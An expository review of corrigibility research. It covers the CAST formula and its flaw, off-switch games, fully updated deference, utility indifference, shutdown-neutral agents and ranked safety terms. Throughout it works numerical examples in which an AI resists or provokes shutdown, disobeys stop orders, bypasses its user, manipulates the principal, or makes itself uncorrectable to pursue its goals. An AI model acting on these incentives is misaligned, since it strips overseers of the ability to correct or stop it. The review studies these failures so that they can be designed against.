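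The fixed Q is now a disadvantage for her, because the formula treats her future self as someone who might want anything, even if she is certain never to want the assistant again. So no evidence about her wishes would change the result.

Harms's remedy was to have the AI serve the principal's current values, as expressed in current actions. This resembles setting the discount factor to zero in Heitzig and Potham's model, which also removed the incentive to disable the buttons. A forum commenter pointed out a practical difficulty to Harms. People want to be able to give an assistant a long task and then stop it halfway, but an assistant still serving the original order has a reason to prevent an order to stop.

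The similarity term penalizes the assistant for discussing the history of philosophy with someone, because this might change their values. It also discourages the assistant from protecting people against manipulation by others. If a propagandist would have changed the woman's values in the assistant's absence, the assistant scores best when her values change in the same way. Harms calls this version obviously inadequate and knows of no better one.

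### Why Harms withdrew the formula

In late 2025, while working through another toy problem, Harms found a much worse fault. The formula subtracts the second average, so an AI can raise its score by making that average as low as possible. The person's action always matches their values in the second average, but only by coincidence in the first. An AI that can tell whether the action matches the values can therefore raise its score by obeying when they differ and doing something terrible when they match.

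The two sets of values from the switch example are enough to show this. Add a third outcome, ruin, which scores −10 under both. One assistant always obeys. The other obeys if the woman's action doesn't match her values, and brings about ruin if it does. The table gives the first score minus the second for each equally likely pair of draws:

| v | v′ | Always obeys | Ruins on a match |
|---|---|---|---|
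| Help | Help | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| Quiet | Quiet | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| Help | Quiet | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Quiet | Help | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 5.5 |

In the top two rows, the ruin appears in both terms and cancels out, so it doesn't affect the assistant's score. In the bottom two, it appears only in the baseline, where it raises the score. The second assistant scores eleven times as high as the obedient one. Real people's actions usually match their values, so in practice this assistant would nearly always choose ruin. Harms adds that an AI could easily ruin things by making itself impossible to correct and then turning as much of the universe as it can into garbage.

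This strategy requires the assistant to know the woman's values from something other than her order, but a milder version doesn't. In that version, when she presses the switch, the assistant stops but also wrecks things that only someone who wanted help would miss, which scores −10 under "help". When she doesn't press it, the assistant runs in a way that only someone who wanted quiet would find unbearable. This version also scores 5.5. She still gets what she ordered, but a mistaken press would be disastrous. Harms noticed this kind of incentive in 2024, called it somewhat worrying, and left it for later.

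The simpler of the two patches Harms considers drops the subtracted term and maximizes the first average alone. In the example, the obedient assistant then scores 1 and the one that ruins on a match scores −4.5, so the fault disappears. But the patched formula gives poor results when an order is unclear. If nine in ten of the value sets in Q favour keeping the assistant on, and the woman mumbles something that could mean either, staying on scores 0.9 and stopping scores 0.1. Harms worries that most values might favour an AI that gathers power on their behalf, so the AI would gather power until someone clarified the order. Dropping the subtracted term also means that an outcome nearly everyone likes counts as power even if no order could change it.

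The other patch keeps the subtraction but draws a third set of values, so that the person's action and real values match only by coincidence in both terms. The assistant that causes ruin when the action and values match now scores 0.25, below the obedient assistant's 0.5. But the assistant that makes each order disastrous for anyone who wouldn't have given it still scores 5.5, because of the minus sign. Harms objects that this version is more complicated, keeps the minus sign and doesn't cleanly capture what power means. It also has the AI reason as if people's values had no connection with their actions, which is false.

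Harms discarded the formula except as a cautionary tale. He says that none of the researchers who read it seemed to notice the fault, although few had checked the mathematics closely. He had already advised against training an AI on it in 2024, preferring that AI systems imitate carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour, so the aim of CAST doesn't depend on the formula. But the formula was also his evidence that corrigibility is a single, coherent property that someone could write down, and that claim now rests on intuition and examples.

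### Whether a near miss corrects itself

Harms keeps the aim mainly because he thinks it would be easier to recover from failing at corrigibility than from failing at human values. An AI with slightly wrong values has a reason to defend them. According to the summary of the interview with Wiblin, an AI that is 90% corrigible may help people fix the other 10%. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had earlier described a "basin of attraction" around corrigibility, in which systems that start close enough move closer with each redesign. Potham and Harms present this as a hypothesis to test experimentally.

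Even before he found the fault in the formula, Harms was unsure how close to fully corrigible an AI would need to be. He described to Wiblin an AI that is 99% corrigible and cares 1% about making paperclips. Escaping from the laboratory would greatly help it make paperclips but would badly violate its corrigibility. Asked how anyone could know which motive would win, he answered "You don't" and called the whole project extremely dangerous.

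He has since become more doubtful about the basin itself. The picture assumes that a system which behaves almost corrigibly is only a few small changes away from a fully corrigible one, which need not be true. Perhaps some neural networks come close to perfect corrigibility but none can reach it. The last step would then require a completely different kind of system, and a change that large could just as easily make things worse.

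Harms credits part of this change of mind to Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen (2025) compares the task to building a new kind of cargo ship when the only place to test it is a lake. Lake tests soon expose leaks and drag, but they can't show whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, so the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. The ocean stands for the period after an AI has helped to run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own goals. Developers can train away each fault they see without learning whether they have removed its cause or only taught the AI to pass the test.

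Gillen also doubts that the AI's help would make up for this, because the AI would itself be guessing about how it will change. And he points to a conflict within CAST. When people and an AI design its successor together, the AI has a reason to let them make certain mistakes, and only its aversion to manipulation stops it.

Commenters on Gillen's essay objected that an AI might notice its goals shifting and report this while it still wanted to help, just as people who lose their religion often have doubts long before they leave. Gillen accepts that this could happen in some cases, but expects many changes to be too quick or too messy to catch. He considers step-by-step development nearly certain to fail. He bases this estimate on imagining flaws that would pass every test, and acknowledges that this method could exaggerate the risk. In *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), Harms still considers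 corrigibility the most plausible way to build a superintelligent AI without losing control of it, while Gillen doubts that attempting CAST would make an early superintelligent AI behave any better.

Experiments could settle some of this, but Harms told Wiblin that essentially none had followed his proposal. He wants a benchmark of short scenarios, studies of whether people agree on which behaviour is corrigible, and attempts to train a model for corrigibility alone. Potham and Harms propose repeating such training on models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters and checking whether new orders reliably override old ones. Some funding is now available for work on corrigibility, and *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* particularly encourages research into its risks, including that obedient AI would strengthen dictatorships.

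The closest experiments test a different design. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) gives a method for converting nearly any goal into a version that leads an AI to accept updates. The AI predicts the reward it would get if it could block updates without penalty, then maximizes that predicted reward without looking further ahead, so it gains nothing by actually blocking an update. Hudson reports corrigible behaviour in small grid worlds and in language models prompted with the method. These tests are modest, but they count against the idea that an AI must give up all other goals before it will accept correction.

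## The view that uncertainty about preferences makes an AI defer

Under CAST, the assistant accepts a stop order because its purpose is to protect the principal's power to give one. In an older proposal, the assistant also accepts the order, but it does so because it is trying to satisfy the principal's preferences and knows it may have misjudged them. It gives the off switch no special status. If the principal reaches for the switch, that is evidence of a misjudgement, so stopping is the helpful thing to do.

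The proposal comes from work on assistance games, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three premises: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially unsure what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. An empowerment-maximizing assistant does not meet the first premise, so the argument does not necessarily apply to it.

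### Acting, switching off or letting the principal decide

*The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, reduces the situation to a single decision. An AI is considering an action that would be worth U to its principal, compared with 0 if the AI is off. The principal knows U. The AI has only a probability for each value that U might take, and it wants the best result for the principal. It has three options, where E stands for the average over the AI's probabilities:

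- Act without asking: E[U]
- Switch itself off: 0
- Propose the action and let the principal decide: E[max(U, 0)]

The third value assumes that the principal always chooses correctly, letting the action go ahead if U is zero or more and pressing the switch if U is negative. The result is the larger of U and 0, which is never less than either, so deferring is never worse on average than acting or switching off. Deferring is strictly better if the AI gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

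Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

- Act: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switch off: 0
- Defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting, which is the expected harm the principal prevents by pressing the switch. If the AI were 99% sure the action was good, acting would be worth 9.8 and deferring 9.9. Even a very confident AI therefore leaves the switch alone, though it gains little by doing so.

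This benefit exists only if the principal's presses depend on U. If the principal pressed at random 40% of the time, deferring would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is less than the 2 that acting is worth. Presses in Heitzig and Potham's model are random in this way.

Thorstad uses the result to question general predictions that AI systems will resist shutdown. An agent that prefers to stay on may prefer to shut down once somebody asks it to, because the request suggests that continuing could be worse than shutting down. Anyone who predicts resistance therefore has to explain why the request would not change the agent's beliefs enough to make it comply.

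The reasoning follows a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967, which *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) describes as a cornerstone of decision theory. Good proved that free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. The agent can always ignore the evidence, and sometimes the evidence leads it to a better choice. In the off-switch game, the AI learns from the principal's decision whether U is positive or negative, and the 4 points in the example are the value of that information.

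An AI that is already certain of U learns nothing from the principal's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that deferring is still optimal for such an AI if the principal never makes a mistake. If the principal might make one, the AI does better by following its own judgement.

### Principals who press by mistake

Real principals do make mistakes. Suppose the principal makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. In the first example, deferring is then worth:

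0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Acting is worth 2, so the AI defers as long as e is below 40%. If the AI is 99% sure that the action is good, deferring is worth 9.9 − 10e and acting is worth 9.8, so it defers only if e is below 1%. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the AI defers to anyone who errs less often than it expects to.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) extended this to any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error. They found that the AI's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the principal's chance of choosing correctly in each case. The AI does better to act alone when the good that mistaken presses of the off switch would block exceeds the harm that correct presses would prevent.

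Whether the AI defers therefore depends on how large it thinks the possible harm is, as well as how likely. If an action has a 99% chance of being worth +10 and a 1% chance of being worth −100, acting is worth 8.9 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.9e, where e is the human's error rate. Deferring is then better if the error rate is below about 9%, compared with 1% when the loss was only 10.

People may also be more careful when more is at stake. *The Off-Switch Game* models this with a standard formula in which the chance of a mistake shrinks as the stakes grow. For example, someone who errs 12% of the time with 10 points at stake errs about 45% of the time with only 1. These errors weaken the case for deferring less, because they mostly affect decisions that matter little. But the formula does not fit every principal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking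 an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where they say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that even a small chance of human error can stop an AI from deferring. In one example, an AI called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value in that range equally likely. The expected value is 40 if Rob books without asking and 40.5 if he asks a perfectly reliable Alice. If her answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being wrong, Rob books without asking. Alice might misspeak, lie, or deceive herself about what she likes, so an error rate above 1.2% is quite plausible.

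The example also separates learning what the principal says from deferring to the principal, which the original game treats as the same thing. Learning leaves the AI free to choose afterwards, whereas deferring commits it to the principal's choice. This makes no difference if the principal is perfectly reliable. But if the AI is 99% sure of its action and the principal errs 2% of the time, then after a press the AI calculates a probability of about two-thirds that the press was a mistake. Good's theorem still holds, since listening did no harm, but the AI carries on despite the press.

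One reply is that an AI should not defer when it has good reason to think the principal is mistaken. Neth grants that this is rational from the AI's point of view, and acceptable from ours if the AI's initial beliefs are sensible. But the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly. If principals can err, whether the AI defers depends on its prior (the probabilities it starts with), and a good prior over human preferences may be as hard to specify as the preferences themselves.

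Designers could instead make the AI less confident, but its decisions would then produce less value on average. Suppose the evidence justifies 99% confidence and the designers make the AI behave as if it were only 60% sure. It will then defer to a principal who errs 30% of the time, and the result will be worth 6.9 on average instead of 9.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations. The AI produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the AI had more actions to choose from.

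### A preference model with an error in it

All these calculations assume that the AI's probabilities are reasonable. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) looks at what happens when a programmer has made a mistake in the part of the system that represents human preferences.

In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on a preference that only the human knows. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the code makes the AI read the −50 as +54. The faulty AI therefore expects the risky action to be worth at least 2 whatever the human prefers. Because it assumes that people occasionally make mistakes, it treats an order to stop as a mistake and carries on. The fault and the bad outcome coincide in 5% of cases, and the resulting average loss of 2.5 points makes the human's expected score for the whole game negative,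 however they play.

The theorem about deferring does not apply here because it assumes that the AI's beliefs about the human's preferences are correct. Carey also tried a version in which the AI is hard-coded to stop when told, and there the human can expect 0.9 points. But if the faulty AI can take a route that avoids the switch, it does, and the human can again expect to lose.

An obvious reply is to design the AI to allow for errors in its own code. Suppose the faulty AI assigns a 1% probability to the correct version of the preferences and expects a mistaken stop order one time in 200. A stop order then raises the probability that the action would be a disaster to one half, which makes carrying on worth about −11, so the AI stops. If it assigns the correct version only a 0.1% probability, carrying on is worth about +21 and it ignores the order. The reply works if the designers anticipated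 the type of mistake they made and gave it enough weight. Carey doubts that they could do this for everything that might matter, because reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Carey recommends a small, separately verified module that shuts the system down even if much of the rest is wrong, and thinks it is feasible to build one within the CIRL framework.

Carey and Everitt later proved that a CIRL agent will shut down when it should if four conditions hold: the agent can work out the human's values from its observations, it controls whether it shuts down, the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, and the agent knows everything else the human has observed. These conditions are sufficient, so an agent that fails one might still behave well. But they are demanding conditions for a safety mechanism meant to work when other things have gone wrong.

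### An AI that knows something the principal doesn't

The original game also assumes that the principal has all the relevant facts. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and finds that an AI can then do better by not deferring, even to a perfectly rational person.

In their main example, a user wants to delete some files and asks an AI to write the code. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The AI's code is equally likely to be legacy code, made for 1.0, or modern code, made for 2.0, and only the AI knows which. Running the code has these payoffs for both of them, and not running it is worth 0:

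| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from the request. A user with version 1.0 would get an average payoff of (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 by agreeing, and so refuses. A user with version 2.0 would get (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2, and so agrees. Half of users agree, so always asking is worth 1 on average.

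The AI does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Running legacy code yields an average of (3 − 1) / 2 = 1. With modern code, the user refuses on version 1.0 and gets 0, but gets 5 on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The overall average is 1.75, and Garber and colleagues prove that no other strategy does better. The AI bypasses the user half the time, even though both want the same thing and neither makes a mistake.

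The natural remedy is for the AI to tell the user which code it has written. The user can then run the code only when it matches the system, for an expected payoff of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, and the AI can always defer. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an AI can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it has observed, or if it knows nothing useful beyond what the human knows.

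Partial remedies are less dependable. In a variant with three system versions, the AI always asks before running code when users know only the first digit of their version number. When they know the full number, the AI runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Better-informed users make better decisions when asked, which changes which cases are worth asking about. Giving the AI a limited channel for messages can also make it defer less. If users don't consider why the AI is asking, giving them more information can even lower the payoff, so the AI may have an incentive to keep them less informed.

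The AI skips the question only when doing so benefits the user on average, but Garber and colleagues argue that this can still be a problem because the payoffs may not capture everything the user cares about. In their example, the worst result of skipping the question is a harmless failure that loses 1 point. But an AI with much better information than its user could apply the same reasoning to irreversible actions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a 2025 paper, adapts their model but gets deference from a dedicated set of reward functions instead of from uncertainty about preferences.

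### Agents that would rather not know

Good's theorem also depends on certain conditions. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* lists several, including that the agent's choices do not affect the facts it is uncertain about. It notes that the guarantee can fail in games, where that condition may not hold. Neth concentrates on two others: the agent must maximize expected utility and be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly.

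Designers might have good reasons to build an AI that does not maximize expected utility, such as wanting it to give extra weight to bad outcomes or to avoid exact probabilities when the evidence is thin. Decision theories with these features sometimes recommend turning down free information, because evidence can mislead. In an extreme case, an AI that judges each option only by its worst possible result would switch itself off rather than consult a principal who might approve a harmful action by mistake.

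The condition about updating is also hard to meet, because exact updating by the rules of probability is computationally intractable in general. Real systems can only approximate it, and a sophisticated AI would know this. Neth shows that if an AI has any doubt about its future updating, however small, it can be rational in some situations for the AI to refuse free information.

Designers could respond by not building AI systems with unusual decision rules. Neth accepts that this is reasonable but sees a real drawback, since many people are risk-averse and might want their assistants to be risk-averse too. A switch that cuts the power avoids the problem of faulty updating, but the AI still has to leave it connected, and it may not do so if it expects the principal to make mistakes.

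Neth concludes that a proof of deference needs assumptions that real AI systems may not satisfy, and that weaker assumptions do not yield a proof. He does not show that failures to defer would be common. An AI that nearly always defers would be good enough for most everyday decisions, but not for decisions that are both catastrophic and irreversible.

### Staying on to learn more

The off-switch game ends after one decision, so an AI that switches off gives up no later opportunities. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the game to 100 rounds. The AI can take two actions, one worth −1 and the other +1, but doesn't know which is which. It proposes the bad one, and the human tells it to shut down. The AI learns that this action is bad, but the other might turn out to be good in the 99 rounds that remain. It therefore disobeys the order and stays on, taking neither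 action for now.

Part of the trouble is that the human can only say yes or "shut down". Freedman and Gleave add a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without switching the AI off. A human who wants to hear another proposal can then say "wait". An order to shut down therefore means no available action is worth taking, so the AI has no reason to disobey it.

That repair again requires a human who doesn't make mistakes, which becomes less realistic as plans get longer and harder to judge. The AI could ask about one small step at a time, but people have limited attention. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be safe but nearly useless. Because each question takes up some of that attention, the best policy is to ask only when the answer is likely to matter. Freedman and Gleave call this kind of behaviour "near-corrigible" and think it may still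 prevent the worst outcomes.

### The problem of fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI has raised a more general version of this objection, which Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out in detail. If an AI defers because it still has something to learn, that reason disappears once it has learned everything it can.

In Arbital's example, the AI starts with three equally likely theories of what people want. It begins to act on the first and sees its programmers approaching the switch, so it rules that theory out, leaving two equally likely ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outcome designed for the correct theory scores 10, one designed for the wrong theory scores 0, and a compromise scores 5. If the AI shuts down, people pursue what they want themselves. They are less capable than the AI but know their own preferences, so they reach 6. This is higher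 than the compromise's score, so the AI shuts down.

Yudkowsky adds another option. The AI can avoid being shut down, study people until it knows which theory is correct, and then act on it. If studying them lowers the score by 1 point, this option scores 9. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain. *The Off-Switch Game* models the human's decision as the only source of information about the objective, but warns that an AI with other sources might disable its switch, learn from them, and then decide.

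Making the AI believe that it can't learn any more doesn't make it defer to people. If it believes that human behaviour reflects the correct theory, it can still learn by watching people, and if it believes otherwise, it has no reason to let them decide.

Russell responded in a short exchange with Yudkowsky, published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). One of his replies is that "do nothing and keep observing" is an action like any other, so the AI should propose it and let the human decide, unless it is sure that observing is harmless. This is a strong reply if the human is rational and informed. In the example, people who knew that the AI would reach 9 would let it stay on, so if they still press the switch, the AI should conclude that staying on would turn out worse than 6.

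To resist, the AI has to explain the press some other way, most likely as a human error. It will do so if none of its theories allows that its own learning could lead it to the wrong conclusion. The objection therefore relies on the two weaknesses already described, fallible principals and faulty preference models, and adds that more learning won't necessarily fix them. The AI in the earlier examples would also tolerate less human error as it learned. At 99% confidence it tolerated an error rate of 1%, but at 99.9% it would tolerate only 0.1%.

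Russell also objects that the example gives the AI absurd beliefs. In Astral Codex Ten's version, the AI is sure that people want the universe filled with office supplies and is unsure only about the type and colour. A sensible prior would never give zero probability to everything else. Even if the prior excluded people's true preferences, it might include an approximation that would give people 99.9% of the possible benefit if the AI acted on it. In that case, people would probably still do far better than through their own efforts.

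Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He also expects any learning rule people currently know how to write to settle on something far from human values. Russell's 99.9% describes how good the outcome is, so an error of that size is harmless by definition. They disagree about whether a small mistake in the learning rule leads to a small loss in the outcome, and neither settles the question. Astral Codex Ten identifies the crux as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

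### Whether a fully informed AI needs to defer

Some defenders of assistance games accept that the AI may stop deferring but deny that this is a problem. They argue that if the AI's learning has converged on the truth about people's preferences, its judgement that a shutdown would be bad for people is correct. Shutting it down would then be a mistake by people's own standards, and they would lose nothing by no longer being able to make that mistake.

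Paul Christiano points out that uncertainty alone does not make an AI corrigible once it has taken in all the evidence, so someone still has to write a learning procedure that gives the right answer in the limit of unlimited data. Many researchers consider that extremely hard, and they became interested in corrigibility because it seemed to offer protection if the procedure was wrong. Christiano sees the argument about updated deference as a good reason to think that uncertainty alone doesn't provide that protection. He sees room for some optimism if the limit is far off, or if the study of human thinking keeps pace with AI, so that people always have a learning procedure good enough for the systems of the day.

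In a comment on the work with Freedman, Gleave gives the example of an AI that has become convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person asks for chocolate, the AI assumes they are embarrassed about having such plain tastes. An AI with some remaining doubt might have changed its mind. An AI that has settled on a mistake will dismiss a press of the off switch just as one that has learned the truth would, so the switch no longer protects anyone from the mistaken AI.

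An AI that knows what people want can still have reasons to defer. *The Off-Switch Game* notes that an AI with perfect knowledge of someone's preferences may lack a fact that the person has, and so may choose something the person knows to be disastrous. Clark (2026) similarly argues in *The Veto Variable* that human oversight is purely a disadvantage to an agent only if the agent regards its goal as settled and trusts itself to pursue that goal without errors that people could correct. An AI that expects to make such errors has a reason to keep the off switch working if it believes that the people who control the switch will notice the errors.

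## The view that accepting shutdown needs its own rule

An AI that expects to make mistakes has a reason to keep its off switch working, but loses that reason once it becomes confident. Some researchers conclude that an AI's acceptance of shutdown shouldn't depend on its goal, whether that is satisfying someone's preferences or widening their options. They want a separate rule that works even when the AI is sure that stopping would be a mistake.

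The obvious candidate is a penalty for tampering with the switch. Soares and colleagues reject it because an agent that still gains by staying on has a reason to look for methods that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. They would rather remove the incentive, and they list five conditions for the agent's scoring rule:

1. It rewards shutting down when someone presses the button.
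2. It gives no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives no reason to cause a press.
4. It rewards building other systems only if those systems also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it rewards the agent's normal task.

In 2015 they knew of no rule that met all five.

### Compensating the assistant for a press

They started with a fixed reward for shutting down. In the overnight example, the woman has 4.09 bits tomorrow if the assistant is running with a working switch. Suppose that after a press the assistant scores a fixed reward instead of her bits. If the reward is 3, it still gains by preventing the press. If the reward is 6, it gains by provoking one, perhaps by taking her to the wrong clinic on purpose. A reward of 4.09 removes both incentives, but only while it matches the bits she would have with the assistant running. Once the assistant can take her to 32 places, that figure rises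 to 5.04, and the assistant again gains by preventing a press.

Utility indifference, a technique from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, keeps adjusting the payment. After a press, the assistant scores:

shutdown score + expected task score without a press − expected shutdown score after a press

Suppose the shutdown score is 0 for stopping and −100 for carrying on. If the woman presses the switch, stopping gives 0 + 4.09 − 0 = 4.09 and carrying on gives −95.91, so the assistant stops. Before she decides, it expects 4.09 whether or not she presses the switch, so it gains nothing by distracting her. It also leaves the switch connected, since removing it would give only 4.

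The compensation also cancels the penalty for failing to stop. Suppose a software update would add two destinations but leave the assistant unable to stop. The woman would have 18 outcomes, or 4.17 bits, instead of 17. After a press the assistant would carry on and score −100, but the formula would subtract that expected −100, so the assistant would still end up with 4.17. It would therefore install the update, however large the penalty. Soares and colleagues prove this in general. In their example, an AI writing software for construction machinery won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines halt on command.

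An empowerment-maximizing assistant does slightly better than that, but only up to the 0.09 bits that a working switch is worth to the woman.

The assistant also behaves as if she will never press the button, which distorts its plans. Suppose it can give her 4 bits on clear days and 2 on snowy ones, and the two are equally common, so the average is 3. If it irritates her so much on snowy days that she always switches it off, every day without a press is a clear one, and its expected score rises to 4. Soares and colleagues call this incentive "managing the news".

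Carey and Everitt analyse a repair called causal indifference. The assistant imagines one world in which someone presses the switch and another in which nobody does, and looks for the plan that does best across both, ignoring its own influence on which one comes about. It now rejects the update, because the update would leave it unable to stop in the imagined world with a press. Provoking presses in the snow also no longer helps, since the imagined world without a press still contains snowy days. But the assistant still has no reason to keep the woman properly informed. If it took her to the wrong clinic and she didn't notice, it would gain nothing by telling her.

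### Having no preference about when to stop

Thornley shows that the problem goes beyond agents that maximize expected utility. In his first theorem, an agent that prefers the future in which nobody presses the shutdown button will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. The proof assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, looks at least one step ahead, and doesn't mind interfering with the button in itself.

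The second theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have a preference about when they are shut down. Thornley imagines an agent that finds between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. If it can rank any two outcomes and always prefers more facts in runs of the same length, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. Under the third theorem, patient agents will also give something up to get the outcome they prefer. For example, an agent that would rather find 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one will give up the 50 to avoid being shut down before it finds the 101.

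An empowerment-maximizing assistant meets these conditions almost by design. Empowerment is measured in bits, so any two futures can be ranked. How the assistant treated the switch affects the number of bits only where it affects the woman's options. A discount factor close to 1 makes the assistant patient.

Thorstad replies that a request to stop can change what an agent prefers. This is a fair reply for agents that care about people's wishes, but an empowerment-maximizing assistant values only people's options, so a request matters only if it changes the assistant's estimate of those options.

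Designers could train the agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button, but Thornley doubts that anyone could check the result. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy, make threats or offer misleading arguments, and it might interfere despite its dislike when enough is at stake.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes dropping the assumption that the agent can rank any two futures. The agent would have preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time before shutdown. Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. An agent that was indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 3 would switch to whichever offered a fourth, but Thornley's agent would still have no preference, because the runs differ in length. Together with some other conditions, this restriction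 on its preferences implies that the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each run length is.

Suppose the assistant can keep the woman busy this evening so that she forgets about the switch. This lowers the chance of a press from 10% to 1%, but it costs her one of tomorrow's options. Her empowerment tomorrow, in bits, would be:

| | Leave her alone | Keep her busy |
|---|---|---|
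| If she presses tonight | 2 | 2 |
| If she doesn't press | 4.09 | 4.00 |
| Average, given the chance of a press | 3.88 | 3.98 |

An ordinary empowerment-maximizing assistant compares the choices by their average, so it keeps her busy. Under Thornley's rule, the assistant compares the choices only within a row, where leaving her alone is never worse and sometimes better. The rule therefore removes the incentive to keep her busy, which remained even when the switch worked and the assistant obeyed it.

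To apply it, designers would have to total the woman's options separately for each possible shutdown time, because an ordinary expected score already averages over those times. They would also have to include her options after shutdown. Otherwise the assistant's score would not reflect how she manages without it.

The rule doesn't make the assistant obey a shutdown command. If she presses the switch and the assistant is able to carry on, stopping and carrying on lead to futures of different lengths, so it has no preference between them. It would also install the update that adds two destinations and disables shutdown, because the update gives 4.17 bits of empowerment instead of 4.09 on any day the assistant is running. Under the rule, the assistant won't give up empowerment to avoid shutdown or to preserve the switch.

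Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward function to train agents in this way, and later work used it in small grid worlds. Thorstad mainly objects that this training makes agents perform worse. In Thorstad's example, the agent can lengthen a two-move game by three moves to collect both coins on the grid. An ordinary agent always does this, but a neutral one chooses at random between the two lengths, even if the longer game contains a fortune. If the woman's assistant were neutral and had to plug itself in every night, it might do so only half the time, leaving her with about 3.04 bits on average instead of 4.09.

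The later grid-world tests measured usefulness by comparing an agent only with the best play at the same length, and the researchers accept that this differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. The loss also arises only where the assistant has to act to keep itself running, so the woman could avoid it by plugging the assistant in herself.

### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* keeps an ordinary task but ranks four safety terms above it. The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of all five terms, with weights far enough apart that the task can never outweigh the safety terms. In the table, the task is the woman's empowerment, and the weights are invented. They meet Nayebi's conditions provided the smallest side effect the system registers scores −0.5.

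| Term | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting unasked or switching itself off | 400 |
| Switch access | 0 if the switch works as well as it would have if the assistant had done nothing, down to −1 | 300 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 200 |
| Low impact | 0 if the action has no side effects, down to −1 | 100 |
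| Task | Bits of empowerment, kept between −5 and 5 | 1 |

Acting without asking lowers the score by 800. Truthfulness, side effects and the task together could offset at most 400 + 100 + 10 = 510 of that loss, so the assistant always asks first. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and minimizes side effects. This holds even if the principal makes mistakes or knows less than the assistant, the cases where uncertainty about preferences failed to guarantee deference.

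The drawback is that the assistant asks about everything, like the household robot that needs permission for each mug. The safety terms also don't determine what it says when it asks. If several statements are true and have no side effects, the choice depends on the task term, so the assistant picks the one most likely to make the woman say yes. Nayebi expects the low-impact term to block true statements that mislead people into irreversible outcomes. But telling her that the library closes at five leads to nothing irreversible, and she could still reach the switch.

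The switch-access term also penalizes improvements, because it penalizes any difference from what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing. If the switch is already broken, the assistant loses up to 300 points for repairing it. Soares and colleagues included repair in their definition of a corrigible agent, but not in their five formal conditions, which Nayebi adopts.

Nayebi also allows for errors, since a real system would have to learn these scores. In the one-round game, the chance of a failure is at most a constant times the total error. With the weights above and no planning error, a mistake of 0.001 in the learned deference score, which runs from −1 to +1, puts this limit at about 5%. A mistake of 0.01 puts it at about 51%, which is too high to give much assurance. Raising all the safety weights together doesn't help much, because it magnifies the errors as well as the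 margins.

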